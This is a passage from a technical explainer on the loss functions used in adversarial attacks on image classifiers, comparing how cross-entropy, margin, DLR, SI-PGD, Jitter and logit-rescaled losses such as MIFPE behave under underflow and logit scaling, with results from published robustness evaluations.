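Both logarithms contain the softmax denominator, and it cancels.

### What the attack gains

The weights of 1 and −1 are constants, so they can't underflow however confident the model is. With a gap of 5,000 between the top two logits, the computed cross-entropy gradient is zero, but the margin gradient keeps its normal direction. APGD can also track its progress again, because a step that narrows the gap from 5,000 to 4,990 raises the margin loss by 10 but leaves the computed cross-entropy at 0.

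The sign of M also shows whether the model is right. M is negative when the prediction is correct and positive when another class has a higher logit than the true class. At exactly 0 the two are tied, which *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) counts as an error. Croce and Hein point out that if an adversarial example exists, the global maximum of this loss is positive. An attack that always found the global maximum would therefore determine, for every image, whether an adversarial example exists. PGD isn't guaranteed to find it, but the loss it is maximizing does have its global maximum at an adversarial example whenever one exists. Cross-entropy has no comparable threshold. With ten classes, a cross-entropy of 1 can come from a correct prediction or a wrong one.

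### Which outputs cross-entropy can reach

In 2020, Ozbulak and colleagues offered a more general account of what separates the two losses, for targeted attacks. An attack that minimizes the cross-entropy of class t follows, apart from the sign, the gradient

Σ p_i ∇(z_i − z_t), with the sum over all classes except t

The weights add up to 1 − p_t. The analysis divides the model's possible outputs into three regions:

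- Where the model gives another class r a probability of at least 0.9, the gradient is close to ∇(z_r − z_t), which is also what a margin loss would give.
- Where no class reaches 0.9, the push is spread over several classes and its total weight is below 1.
- Where class t itself has at least 0.9, the gradient approaches zero.

The attack can therefore reach the last region but can't go far into it. Taking the sign of the gradient helps until its entries round to zero. (The theorem gives a limit of zero throughout this region, but the weights still sum to 0.1 at p_t = 0.9.) This is why cross-entropy is poorly suited to making the high-confidence images that κ is meant to produce.

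Fading gradients are much less of a problem for measuring robustness with a targeted attack, because the gradient fades only after the attack has succeeded. In an untargeted attack, the corresponding factor, 1 − p_y, is smallest at the start.

The accompanying experiment attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ozbulak and colleagues scaled every step so that the absolute pixel changes added up to the same total. Cross-entropy needed 55 steps on average to produce the target class, a margin loss with κ = 20 needed 95, and the sign of the cross-entropy gradient needed 116. The result for the sign gradient is weak evidence about attacks under the maximum norm, because a fixed total puts a method that changes every pixel equally at a disadvantage. The theorem doesn't explain why cross-entropy needed fewer steps than the margin loss, because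 the two gradients are nearly the same where the attack starts. The experiment weighted the two logits in the margin loss separately to hold the lead at 20, which may have slowed that attack.

### When the runner-up is the wrong rival

Because the margin loss ignores every rival except the runner-up, it can lead the attack toward a class that can't overtake the true class within the budget. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier with three classes and one input value. Moving the input to the right raises the logit of a rival that never overtakes the true class within the budget, while moving it to the left raises the logit of one that does. The margin loss uses only the highest rival logit, so its graph is a valley with the original input near the bottom. A random start has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side, and two starts find the adversarial example 75% of the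 time. Cross-entropy can fail in the same way, since for a linear classifier its graph also has at most one valley and no peak between the ends.

The gradient of the margin loss also jumps when a different class becomes the runner-up. Suppose the third class's logit in the running example rises from 4.9 to 5.1 while the runner-up's stays at 5. The margin loss then moves all the weight it had on the old runner-up to the third class. Under cross-entropy, the weights on the two classes change only from about 0.52 and 0.48 to about 0.48 and 0.52.

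Such jumps seem to be rare in practice, and too few changes of runner-up may be the bigger problem. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) counted these changes on CIFAR-10 with the margin loss. The runner-up changed at least once on 1.36% of images under APGD and on 42.47% under ACG, the paper's own attack, which mixes each gradient with the previous search direction and moves further between steps. ACG succeeded where APGD had failed on 0.68% of all images, and on 96.14% of those it ended on a different class from APGD.

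### The effect of scale

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies the margin loss and its gradient by the same constant. With a factor of 40, the example's margin goes from −3 to −120 and the gradient becomes 40 times as large. The signs of the gradient stay the same, so PGD takes exactly the same steps. APGD uses loss values only to check which is higher, so its run is the same too.

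Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradient in principle. But with logits around 10 and slopes around 0.001, single precision would preserve practically every sign under any factor from 10⁻³⁰ to 10³⁰. In the example, cross-entropy lost its whole gradient at a factor of 40.

Scaling the logits has a different effect when the scale varies among the images within the budget. If a small change to the image halves all three logits, to 4, 2.5 and 0.5, the margin loss rises from −3 to −1.5, but the classes keep their order and the runner-up's logit is still the same fraction of the true class's. The gradient includes this effect, so on some models an attack can use its steps to shrink the logits instead of changing the prediction.

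## How does the difference-of-logits-ratio loss ignore the scale of the logits?

The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR loss, divides the margin loss by another gap between logits of the same image. If all the logits double, both gaps double and their ratio stays the same. Croce and Hein define it as

DLR = (max z_i − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3)), with the maximum over all rivals i

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits, including the true class's. The numerator is the margin loss M. In the running example, with logits of 8, 5 and 1, the loss is (5 − 8) / (8 − 1) = −3/7, or about −0.43.

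### Why shifts and scales cancel

Replace every logit z_i with a·z_i + b, where a is positive and b is any number. The classes keep their order, so the same classes supply the logits in the formula. If r is the highest rival, the loss becomes

(a·z_r + b − a·z_y − b) / (a·z_(1) + b − a·z_(3) − b) = a(z_r − z_y) / a(z_(1) − z_(3))

The constant b cancels within each difference and the factor a cancels in their ratio, which leaves the original loss. Multiplying the example's logits by 10 gives a loss of −30/70 and multiplying them by 40 gives −120/280, both equal to −3/7.

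The proof applies to one image at a time, so a and b can differ between images. Two classifiers related in this way have the same DLR loss everywhere, and therefore the same gradient.

Croce and Hein exaggerate slightly in concluding that the loss has "the same degrees of freedom as the decision of the classifier". Cubing all the logits preserves their order, and so every decision, but it turns 8, 5 and 1 into 512, 125 and 1, and the loss falls from −0.43 to −0.76.

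### Why the denominator uses the third-highest logit

The loss doesn't divide by the gap between the top two logits, though that would be a simpler measure of scale, because the ratio would then be constant whenever the model is right. In that case the true class has the highest logit, z_y, and the runner-up has the second-highest, z_r, so the ratio would be (z_r − z_y) / (z_y − z_r) = −1. The gradient would therefore be zero on every image that the attack still has to get misclassified.

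With the third-highest logit in the denominator, the loss on a correctly classified image lies between −1 and 0. It is −1 when the second and third logits are equal and 0 when the top two are equal. It is positive only if the model misclassifies the image, so its sign has the same meaning as the sign of the margin loss.

### The gradient also pushes the third class down

Let u be the class with the third-highest logit and D = z_y − z_u the denominator for a correctly classified image. Let f = (z_y − z_r) / D, which is the DLR loss without its minus sign. The quotient rule gives

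∇DLR = (1/D) · ( ∇z_r − (1 − f) ∇z_y − f ∇z_u )

In the example, D is 7 and f is 3/7. The true class gets a weight of −4/49, the runner-up 7/49 and the third class −3/49. The attack lowers the third class's logit because that increases the denominator. If this logit falls from 1 to −2, the loss rises from −3/7 to −3/10, although the runner-up is no closer to the true class.

Setting the runner-up's weight to 1 makes the three losses easiest to compare. The last column shows how much each unadjusted loss changes if all three logits shrink by 1%.

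| Loss | True class | Runner-up | Third class | Change if the logits shrink by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −1.02 | 1 | 0.02 | +0.0015 |
| Margin | −1 | 1 | 0 | +0.03 |
| DLR | −0.57 | 1 | −0.43 | 0 |

DLR and the margin loss can move a pixel in opposite directions. Suppose that raising a pixel closes the runner-up's gap to the true class with a slope of 0.1 and the third class's gap with a slope of 0.5. The margin loss moves the pixel up. DLR gives the third class's gap a relative weight of −3/7, so the weighted sum is 0.1 − 0.21, which is negative, and DLR moves the pixel down. This happens whenever the third class's slope has the same sign as the runner-up's and is more than 7/3 times as steep. In this example, cross-entropy and the margin loss moved the pixel in opposite directions only when that ratio was above 55, so DLR differs from the margin loss much more often than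 cross-entropy does.

The difference shrinks as the attack progresses, because f falls towards 0 as the runner-up approaches the true class, and the direction becomes that of the margin loss. Croce and Hein describe the denominator as a bias towards changing the decision, because the loss is higher where the top two logits are nearly equal and the third is well below them.

At the other extreme, f is 1 when the second and third logits are equal. With logits of 8, 5 and 5, the weights are 0 for the true class and 1/3 and −1/3 for the two rivals, so the step pushes the rivals apart without acting on the true class's logit. With logits of 8, 5 and 4.9, the true class's weight is still 3% of the runner-up's. It grows as the rivals separate, but the attack may first use steps to widen a gap that doesn't affect the prediction.

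### Where the formula breaks down

A model with two classes has no third-highest logit, so the DLR loss is undefined. Another denominator wouldn't help. Two logits have only one gap between them, and a positive factor can give that gap any size without changing its sign. A loss that ignores both shift and scale can therefore depend only on which logit is higher, which makes it as flat as the 0-1 loss. (Targeted DLR needs at least four classes, because its denominator also uses the fourth-highest logit.)

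*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in models that classify a bubble on a scanned ballot as marked or blank. The researchers kept only the numerator of the DLR loss, which is the margin loss, and compared it with cross-entropy in APGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. The models had no defenses, but several were so confident that the cross-entropy gradient was zero. For one marked image, a ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The gap of 97.8 lies between the two single-precision limits of about 88 and 103, so the smaller probability becomes zero only if the computer discards subnormal numbers.

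The table shows the robust accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained without borderline marks.

| Budget | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attack replace any image with any other, so if robust accuracy is 100% at this budget, the attack must have failed. The two losses gave identical results on a linear model, whose cross-entropy gradient never vanished on the bubbles. Mahmood and colleagues report that the difference-of-logits-ratio loss worked as expected without its denominator.

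With three or more classes, the DLR loss can become constant after the attack has succeeded. If the true class falls to third place, the numerator and the denominator are both z_(1) − z_(3), so the loss is 1 and its gradient is zero. In the example, this would happen if the true class had the logit of 1 and the rivals had 8 and 5. With four or more classes, the true class can fall below third place, where the loss exceeds 1 and has a gradient again. The flat region doesn't affect robust accuracy, because the model has already misclassified the image, but it could stop an attack that needs a very confident mistake, for example to fool a second model.

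The ratio is also undefined if the top three logits are equal. AutoAttack's code avoids division by zero by adding 10⁻¹² to the denominator, which is negligible unless those logits are almost identical.

### What the invariance buys

PGD with sign steps already ignores any constant factor on the margin loss, so the cancellation in DLR can't improve the attack merely because a model has large logits. Results on the model that Atzmon and colleagues trained, which has logit gaps in the thousands, confirm this. Six versions of PGD reduced its robust accuracy to about 40% to 42% with the margin loss, but only to between 44.45% and 57.45% with DLR. The attack was weaker with DLR in all six comparisons, by as much as 17 points when the steps were small.

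DLR can still help when the scale varies with the image. Write the logits as z = s·v, where the number s is their overall scale and v contains their relative sizes. Both depend on the image, so the product rule gives

∇M(z) = s ∇M(v) + M(v) ∇s

M(v) is negative while the model classifies the input correctly, so the second term pushes the attack towards smaller logits, which can waste its steps. The DLR loss is the same for z and v, so its gradient has no such term. The last column of the earlier table shows this for the example.

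The invariance also affects which image APGD keeps, because APGD compares loss values between steps. A constant scale preserves the order of the margin losses, but a scale that varies between steps can change it. Suppose one image has logits of 8, 5 and 1, and another has 3, 1 and 0, with the correct class first. The margin loss is higher on the second image (−2 against −3), so APGD would keep that one. DLR is higher on the first (−0.43 against −0.67), because its runner-up is closer relative to the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.

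*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defense that creates such a varying scale by multiplying the logits by a new random positive number at every query. It targets black-box attackers, who see only the model's output scores. The prediction stays the same, but a small multiplier can make an unhelpful change look like progress. With multipliers of 0.5 and 2, the margin loss on the same example image would be −1.5 and −6, while DLR would be −3/7 both times. An attacker who sees all the probabilities could calculate DLR without seeing the logits, because the logarithms of the probabilities are the scaled logits minus a constant, and DLR cancels both the scale and the constant. This works only if the reported probabilities are precise enough.

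On another CIFAR-10 defense in Croce and Hein's tests, plain PGD with a step size of a quarter of the budget left 65.86% robust accuracy with the margin loss and 49.01% with DLR. This gap must come from the direction of the steps, because a constant scale can't explain it and plain PGD doesn't compare loss values.

That still leaves two possible explanations, because the push on the third class and the removal of the scale come from the same part of the gradient:

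∇DLR = (1/D) · (∇M + f ∇D)

The term f ∇D lowers the third class's logit and also cancels the margin gradient's tendency to shrink the logits. Dividing the margin by a different measure of scale, such as the standard deviation of all the logits, would also cancel that tendency but spread the additional gradient over more classes. Comparing the resulting loss with DLR could help separate the two effects.

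Multiplying the logits by a constant does matter in attacks that balance the loss against another quantity, such as the size of the change to the input. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, for example, multiplying the logits by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the constant c by 10. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which also searches for the smallest successful change, uses DLR with the sign reversed to test for misclassification, citing the risk of gradient masking under extreme scaling. Using DLR also gives the weight on the misclassification condition a similar meaning for every model.

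FAB, one of AutoAttack's four parts, avoids dependence on scale in a different way. It estimates the distance to a decision boundary by dividing a logit gap by its slope, which cancels the scale. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that FAB returns the same image after any positive rescaling or shift of the logits.

### SI-PGD attacks angles

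SI-PGD, the method proposed in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, removes the scale before the logits are formed. The last layer of a typical classifier computes the logit of class k from a list of features h:

z_k = W_k · h + b_k = |W_k| |h| cos θ_k + b_k

W_k is the list of weights for class k, b_k is a constant called the bias, and θ_k is the angle between W_k and h. SI-PGD replaces each logit with s·cos θ_k, where s is a fixed number, and then runs ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy of these values. Multiplying every W_k and b_k by the same positive constant scales the logits but doesn't change the angles, so the attack takes the same steps.

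The paper argues that the gradient can't vanish through saturation, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Its proof leaves out the factor s that multiplies the cosines. In the experiments s is 15, which allows gaps of up to 30 between logits. That is far below the single-precision underflow limit of about 103, but above the limit of 16.6 at which common software can lose the true-class term. However, two cosines must differ by more than 1.1 to produce a gap of 16.6.

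The paper presents s as an aid to numerical stability, but s also controls how the attack distributes weight among the rival classes. With s = 1, no rival could get more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. With s = 15, a difference of 0.2 between two rivals' cosines gives one about 20 times the weight of the other.

SI-PGD uses only the angles, but the model's decision also depends on the lengths of the weight vectors and on the biases. The attack can therefore reach a point where a wrong class has the largest cosine but the model still classifies the input correctly. For example, suppose the correct class and a wrong class have no bias, weight vectors of lengths 2 and 1, and cosines of 0.5 and 0.6. The wrong class has the larger cosine, but the model predicts the correct class because 2 × 0.5 is greater than 1 × 0.6.

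The main comparison used seven robust CIFAR-10 models, a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. SI-PGD reduced robust accuracy the most on all seven. In single runs, robust accuracy under SI-PGD was 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with cross-entropy, 1.9 to 3.3 points lower than with DLR, and 0.2 to 1.2 points lower than with the margin loss. With five restarts, the gap to the margin loss was 0.06 to 0.9 points. Scale invariance alone can't account for these gains, since DLR is also scale-invariant and did worse than the margin loss on every model.

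The advantage disappeared on models trained against the attack. The paper also proposes a defense that trains on images generated with SI-PGD and adds a cosine term to the training loss. The table gives robust accuracies for ResNet-18 models trained using TRADES, with and without this addition.

| Training | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | SI-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.23% | 52.67% | 52.24% | 50.06% |
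| TRADES with the cosine method, s = 15 | 58.73% | 53.56% | 54.77% | 50.60% |
| TRADES with the cosine method, s = 60 | 57.38% | 52.20% | 58.47% | 49.06% |

In the last row, SI-PGD overestimates robustness by more than nine points relative to AutoAttack, and even cross-entropy comes slightly closer. Someone who tested only with SI-PGD would rank this model first, although it ranks last under AutoAttack.

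### Jitter adds noise to normalized outputs

Jitter, from *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them, multiplies them by α = 10, and applies softmax. The scaled logits differ by at most 20, so the softmax probabilities can't underflow. The example's logits become 10, 6.25 and 1.25, and the true class gets a probability of 0.98 whatever the scale of the original logits.

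Jitter's normalization ignores the scale of the logits, but adding a constant to all of them still changes its result. Adding 100 to the example's logits gives 108, 105 and 101, which become 10, 9.72 and 9.35 after normalization. The true class's probability falls to 0.44, although softmax without the normalization would give the same probabilities as before. The strength of the normalization therefore depends on an offset that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

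Jitter then adds Gaussian noise to the probabilities and maximizes their Euclidean distance from the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The noise is a response to the paper's finding that untargeted attacks lead robust models into only a few of the wrong classes. With a Euclidean loss, the gradient with respect to each probability is proportional to the difference between its noisy value and its correct value. Drawing new noise at each step therefore changes how strongly the attack pushes toward each wrong class, and may lead it to a class it would otherwise not reach. The noise also changes the loss of an unchanged image, so comparing losses between steps is less reliable.

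Once the model misclassifies the image, Jitter divides the loss by the size of the change to the image, so the attack favors smaller changes. This has no effect on robust accuracy. The paper reports a higher success rate than earlier losses on all 19 robust models it tested. That result reflects the noise and the Euclidean loss as well as the normalization, so it isn't evidence that scale invariance alone helps.

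## Can cross-entropy be repaired by rescaling the logits first?

Rescaling the logits before the softmax repairs cross-entropy on models with very large logits, and it also strengthens the attack on many models that never saturate. Dividing by a constant helped on the model that Atzmon and colleagues trained, but the right constant varies between images. Yu and Xu therefore divide each image's logits by that image's logit gap at every step. They credit the improvement to smaller floating-point errors, but judging by their experiments, on most models the attack probably improves because rescaling changes how cross-entropy weights the rival classes.

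### Dividing by the logit gap

Yu and Xu call their loss MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors":

MIFPE = CE(T · z / Δ), where Δ = z_(1) − z_(2)

Δ is the gap between the two highest logits, and T is a fixed number, usually 1. After the division, the gap is always T.

In the running example, with logits of 8, 5 and 1, the gap is 3 and the rescaled logits are 2.67, 1.67 and 0.33. The true class's probability falls from 0.952 to 0.683. If all the logits are 40 times as large, the gap is 120 and the rescaled logits are the same, so the gradient that vanished in single precision is nonzero again. With T = 1, the top probability cannot exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

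The program treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. For a correctly classified image this gives

∇MIFPE = (T/Δ) · Σ p_i ∇(z_i − z_y), with the sum over all rivals i

where the p_i are the probabilities after rescaling. If Δ were not held constant, the loss would be useless. In a two-class model, the rescaled gap would be T for every image, so the loss would be constant and its gradient zero. In the three-class example, the attack could raise the loss by widening the gap between the true class and the runner-up, because that brings the third class relatively closer.

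Holding Δ constant fixes the gradient but not the loss value, which is a poor measure of progress. With logits of 8, 5 and 1 the loss is 0.38. If the runner-up rises to 7, the loss falls to 0.31, although the image is much closer to being misclassified. APGD relies on loss values, so it would be safer to track the margin loss there. Even so, replacing DLR with MIFPE in APGD lowered robust accuracy from 45.90% to 40.49% in one of Yu and Xu's tests. (The caption names a TRADES model, but the numbers match the model that Atzmon and colleagues trained.)

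In the main comparison, Yu and Xu ran PGD for 100 steps with momentum and a shrinking step size. MIFPE reduced robust accuracy more than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR did on every model they tested, though sometimes by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. On the TRADES model, robust accuracy was 53.22% with MIFPE and 55.21% with cross-entropy. Without momentum or the shrinking step size, the figures were 53.42% and 55.46%, so the advantage doesn't depend on them.

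### How T distributes the push among rivals

T also determines how much each rival contributes to the step. After rescaling, the runner-up r outweighs another rival i by a factor of

exp( T · (z_r − z_i) / Δ )

As T grows, this factor grows without limit for every rival below the runner-up, so all the weight moves to the runner-up and the direction becomes that of the margin loss. As T approaches 0, the factor approaches 1 for every rival, so each rival's weight approaches 1/(K − 1). The attack then raises the average rival logit relative to the true class's, regardless of which rivals are close.

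Ordinary cross-entropy corresponds to T = Δ, which is 3 in the example. The table lists the weights at this and other values of T, and the runner-up's share in the ten-class version, where eight classes have a logit of 1.

| T | Runner-up | Third class | Runner-up's share with ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 32% |
| 3 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 87% |
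| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

At this image, MIFPE with T = 1 spreads its push more widely than cross-entropy does. The opposite happens near the decision boundary, because MIFPE divides the logits by Δ, which shrinks there. With logits of 8, 7.9 and 7.5, cross-entropy gives the two rivals weights of 0.60 and 0.40, while MIFPE gives them 0.98 and 0.02. A run with MIFPE can therefore start by pushing toward several classes and end by pushing mostly toward the closest one.

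In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) derived the same two limits for cross-entropy with a temperature, a constant that divides the logits, so a low temperature corresponds to a large T. They attacked an undefended ImageNet model, then recorded the true class's average rank among the 1,000 classes. The rank was 347 at a temperature of 1/8, 753 at 1 and 999.6 at 8, compared with 1,000 for a loss that weights all classes equally. Temperature therefore affects how far the attack pushes the true class down the ranking. But cross-entropy, the margin loss and the equal-weight loss all fooled the model on every image, so these results don't show which temperature best tests a defense.

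In the same year as Yu and Xu, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, also proposed dividing the logits by the gap between the top two, but they wanted images made on one model to cause a second model to predict a chosen class. They blamed saturation, where cross-entropy almost stops increasing the target's lead once the target's probability nears 1, and didn't mention rounding. In attacks from a ResNet-50 on a DenseNet-121, ordinary cross-entropy succeeded on 42.7% of images after 300 steps. Dividing by the gap raised this to 76.5%, and a fixed temperature of 5 raised it to 77.8%. At a temperature of 100 the rate was 72.3%, close to the 71.8% from maximizing the target's logit alone, as expected from the equal-weight limit. The best choice varied by model, and the follow-up *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) treats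 this as a practical drawback.

A temperature used only in training can create the problem that MIFPE repairs. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers at temperatures up to 100, then removed the temperature before attacking them. The classifier trained at 100 kept an accuracy of 94.29% under PGD with cross-entropy, almost the same as its 95.05% on unaltered images, but only 37.32% under an attack listed as C&W. Saturation is a likelier explanation for the PGD result than the gain in robustness that Xuan and colleagues report, because a network trained with its logits divided by 100 can learn logits 100 times as large.

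### Rounding error or rival weights?

To find the best T, Yu and Xu attacked the TRADES model with T fixed at values from 0.1 to more than 100. In half precision, the attack was strongest near T = 1 and weakened on either side, until it failed at the underflow threshold. They also calculated the gradient's relative error for a two-class problem in half precision. This error was also lowest near T = 1, and they concluded that rounding error drives the attack's performance.

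The rival weights could produce a similar curve. If T is very small, much of the gradient goes toward classes that can't overtake the true class within the perturbation budget. If T is large, the only rival that affects the gradient is the runner-up, which may be the wrong one to target.

Changing the number format helps separate the two explanations because it changes the rounding errors but leaves the rival weights practically the same. Rounding errors are about 8,000 times smaller in single precision than in half precision, and about 500 million times smaller again in double precision. Yu and Xu repeated the test in all three formats and found a similar pattern each time, except that the attack failed at a different threshold. Ordinary PGD's result also barely changed. Yu and Xu took this to mean that higher precision isn't a practical remedy, but it is also strong evidence that rounding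 error did not cause most of the loss in performance between the extremes.

The margin loss provides another check because it avoids the softmax errors. If those errors were the main problem, MIFPE should do no better than the margin loss. That holds for the model with logit gaps in the thousands, where MIFPE left 40.06% and the margin loss left 40.07%. But MIFPE was ahead by 0.72 points on the TRADES model and by 2.23 points on a standard adversarially trained ResNet-50. Something other than softmax error must explain those differences, and the obvious candidate is the weight on the remaining rivals.

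Concentrating the gradient on fewer classes may also explain MIFPE's largest gain on a model without underflow. On the hypersphere-embedding model, robust accuracy was 53.85% under MIFPE and 61.43% under cross-entropy. This model's logit gaps are below 1, so dividing by them enlarges the logits and concentrates the gradient, which cross-entropy spreads over many classes. The probabilities are of ordinary size, and single precision stores them to about seven digits.

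Yu and Xu themselves argue that the other rivals matter. They enlarged the logits until the exponentials of all but the top n classes underflowed, and found that the attack on the TRADES model grew stronger as n rose from 3 to 10. This broadly fits the weighting explanation, but the experiment changes more than the number of classes. If the lowest logit in the ten-class example were −2 instead of 1, the logits would have to be multiplied by about 10.3 to make only that class underflow in single precision. A class with a logit of 1 would still be included, but its weight would be nearly 10¹⁸ times smaller than the runner-up's. The runner-up's own gap would become 31, large enough for common software to lose the true-class term. Smaller values of n require even larger multipliers, so rounding error introduced by the experiment could explain some of the attack's weakness at those values.

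As further evidence of rounding error, Yu and Xu cite images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. On these images, cross-entropy quickly brought the gap between the true class and the runner-up close to zero and then stalled, which they attribute to a relative error that grows near the boundary. But cross-entropy can also stall there in exact arithmetic, because it may still be pushing toward a third class, as in the example with logits of 8, 7.9 and 7.5.

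### Choosing T at every step

In 2025, Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed T = 1 with a value calculated before each step, and called the result T-MIFPE. In their theory, the best T minimizes the ratio of the largest possible rounding error to the size of the gradient term that matters most to the attack. They treat the rounding error as fixed, so this T is the one that makes the term's coefficient largest. In the table, c is T/Δ, p_top is the highest rescaled probability, t is the target class, and λ is the underflow threshold, about 103 in single precision.

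| Situation | Coefficient | Best T |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, still classified correctly | c(1 − p_top) | At a peak, found from the logits |
| Untargeted, already misclassified | c · p_top | λΔ / (z_(1) − z_y), but at least 1 |
| Targeted, target not yet reached | c(p_top − p_t) | λΔ / (z_(1) − z_t), but at least 1 |
| Targeted, target reached | c(1 − p_top) | At a peak, found from the logits |

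In the first case, raising T increases c but brings p_top closer to 1, so the coefficient rises and then falls. Setting its derivative to zero gives

T = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

where B is the sum of exp(c(z_j − z_(1))) over all classes, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z_(1). B and S depend on T through c, so the equation has to be solved numerically. For the running example the answer is about 1.1, which changes the rival weights only from 0.79 and 0.21 to 0.82 and 0.18. For a two-class model it is always about 1.28.

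In the second and third cases, the coefficient keeps growing with T, so in theory the best T is the largest one that doesn't cause underflow. The second case doesn't affect robust accuracy, because the attack has already succeeded. In the third, targeting the example's third class gives T ≈ 44, which puts almost all the weight on the current top class and makes the loss effectively a targeted margin loss. The experiments covered only untargeted attacks, so they didn't test this prediction.

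The assumption of a fixed rounding error is doubtful. Floating-point numbers are spaced more finely as they get smaller, so multiplying a term by a constant barely changes its relative error unless it underflows. Subtracting p_top from 1 does produce a fixed error, but the relative error then depends only on 1 − p_top and keeps shrinking as T falls, with no minimum near T = 1. In practice, the theory selects the T that gives a large gradient, but PGD with sign steps discards the gradient's size. A larger gradient could help in half precision, where small values may underflow during backpropagation, but multiplying the whole loss by a constant would do the same without changing the rival weights.

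The results show little benefit from recalculating T. The table gives robust accuracies after 100 steps of PGD, and its last column gives the best known result from a much longer set of attacks. MMA training is a defense that adapts the training budget to each image, and adversarial weight perturbation also alters the model's weights during training.

| Dataset and model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | Best known |
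|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TRADES | 93.69% | 93.88% | 94.49% | 93.63% | 93.62% | 92.71% |
| MNIST, MMA training | 95.09% | 95.33% | 95.59% | 94.91% | 94.80% | 91.40% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
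| CIFAR-100, adversarial weight perturbation | 33.09% | 30.74% | 31.13% | 29.32% | 29.28% | 28.86% |

T-MIFPE usually beats MIFPE by a few hundredths of a point, but it did slightly worse on two ImageNet models. These differences are no larger than those between runs. In 2023, plain MIFPE left the TRADES model with 53.22% accuracy, lower than either 2025 figure. The cross-entropy, margin and DLR figures match the 2023 ones to the hundredth, although Yu and colleagues describe a different step-size schedule. They probably carried those figures over, which makes small differences between the columns less reliable. Neither version comes close to the best known result on the MMA models, so rescaling doesn't fix every problem with a single attack.

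### Softmax inside the network

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, also use softmax in their intermediate layers. Each attention block computes a score for every pair of patches, and softmax turns the scores into weights that determine how much information each patch takes from the others. Rescaling the final logits can't prevent these inner softmaxes from saturating.

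Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, measured the gap between the two highest scores in a normally trained transformer, ViT-B16. Their plots extend to gaps of about 200 in the sixth block and 1,000 in the twelfth, far above the threshold for underflow in single precision. They argue that this underflow masks the gradient.

Their attack, Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS), multiplies the scores in each block by a factor between 10⁻⁷ and 1. It first uses gradient ascent to search for factors that maximize the difference between the internal features of the original and rescaled models. It then runs an ordinary attack on the rescaled model. The table shows results for an adversarially trained ViT-B16 with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The middle column uses a single hand-chosen factor for all blocks.

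| Dataset and loss | No rescaling | One factor for all blocks | AAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 61.10% | 59.43% | 58.01% |
| CIFAR-10, margin | 59.98% | 58.13% | 57.73% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 30.01% | 27.76% | 27.02% |
| CIFAR-100, margin | 29.03% | 27.08% | 26.31% |

The margin loss bypasses the final softmax, but AAS still lowered the robust accuracy measured with this loss by more than two points on both datasets. The final softmax therefore can't be the only obstacle.

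At the output, the vanishing factor 1 − p_y multiplies the whole gradient, so it would not affect signed steps in exact arithmetic. In an attention block, however, the gradient through the scores is added to gradients that reach the image by other routes, including through the content that the patches pass on. If attention is saturated, the gradient through the scores is tiny compared with the rest even in exact arithmetic, so enlarging it changes the direction of the attack as well as correcting underflow.

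Rescaling attention also changes the model's predictions, which dividing the final logits never does. AAS lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 87.43% to 87.31%. An image that fools the rescaled model may not fool the original, so a test is valid only if it checks every image on the original. Jain and Dutta list a changed clean accuracy beside each rescaled result, which suggests that they may have measured robust accuracy on the rescaled model too. The weakness they found still appears to be real. For a similar CIFAR-10 transformer, robust accuracy was 59.12% under PGD, 54.24% under PGD with AAS and 53.14% under AutoAttack, which doesn't rescale attention.

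The test with a single factor also casts doubt on the explanation. A factor of 10⁻⁴ should make almost every attention weight equal, yet the model still classified 86.23% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and PGD became only 0.87 points stronger. Either this model depends very little on which patches attend to which, or the factor was applied differently from the printed formula.

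## Can the loss rise while the prediction stays correct?

The loss can rise while the prediction stays correct. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, but the prediction changes only if another class becomes more likely than the true one. An attack can therefore raise the loss by spreading probability over many other classes without making any of them more likely than the true class. This can happen even when the gradient is exact, unlike the problem caused by underflow.

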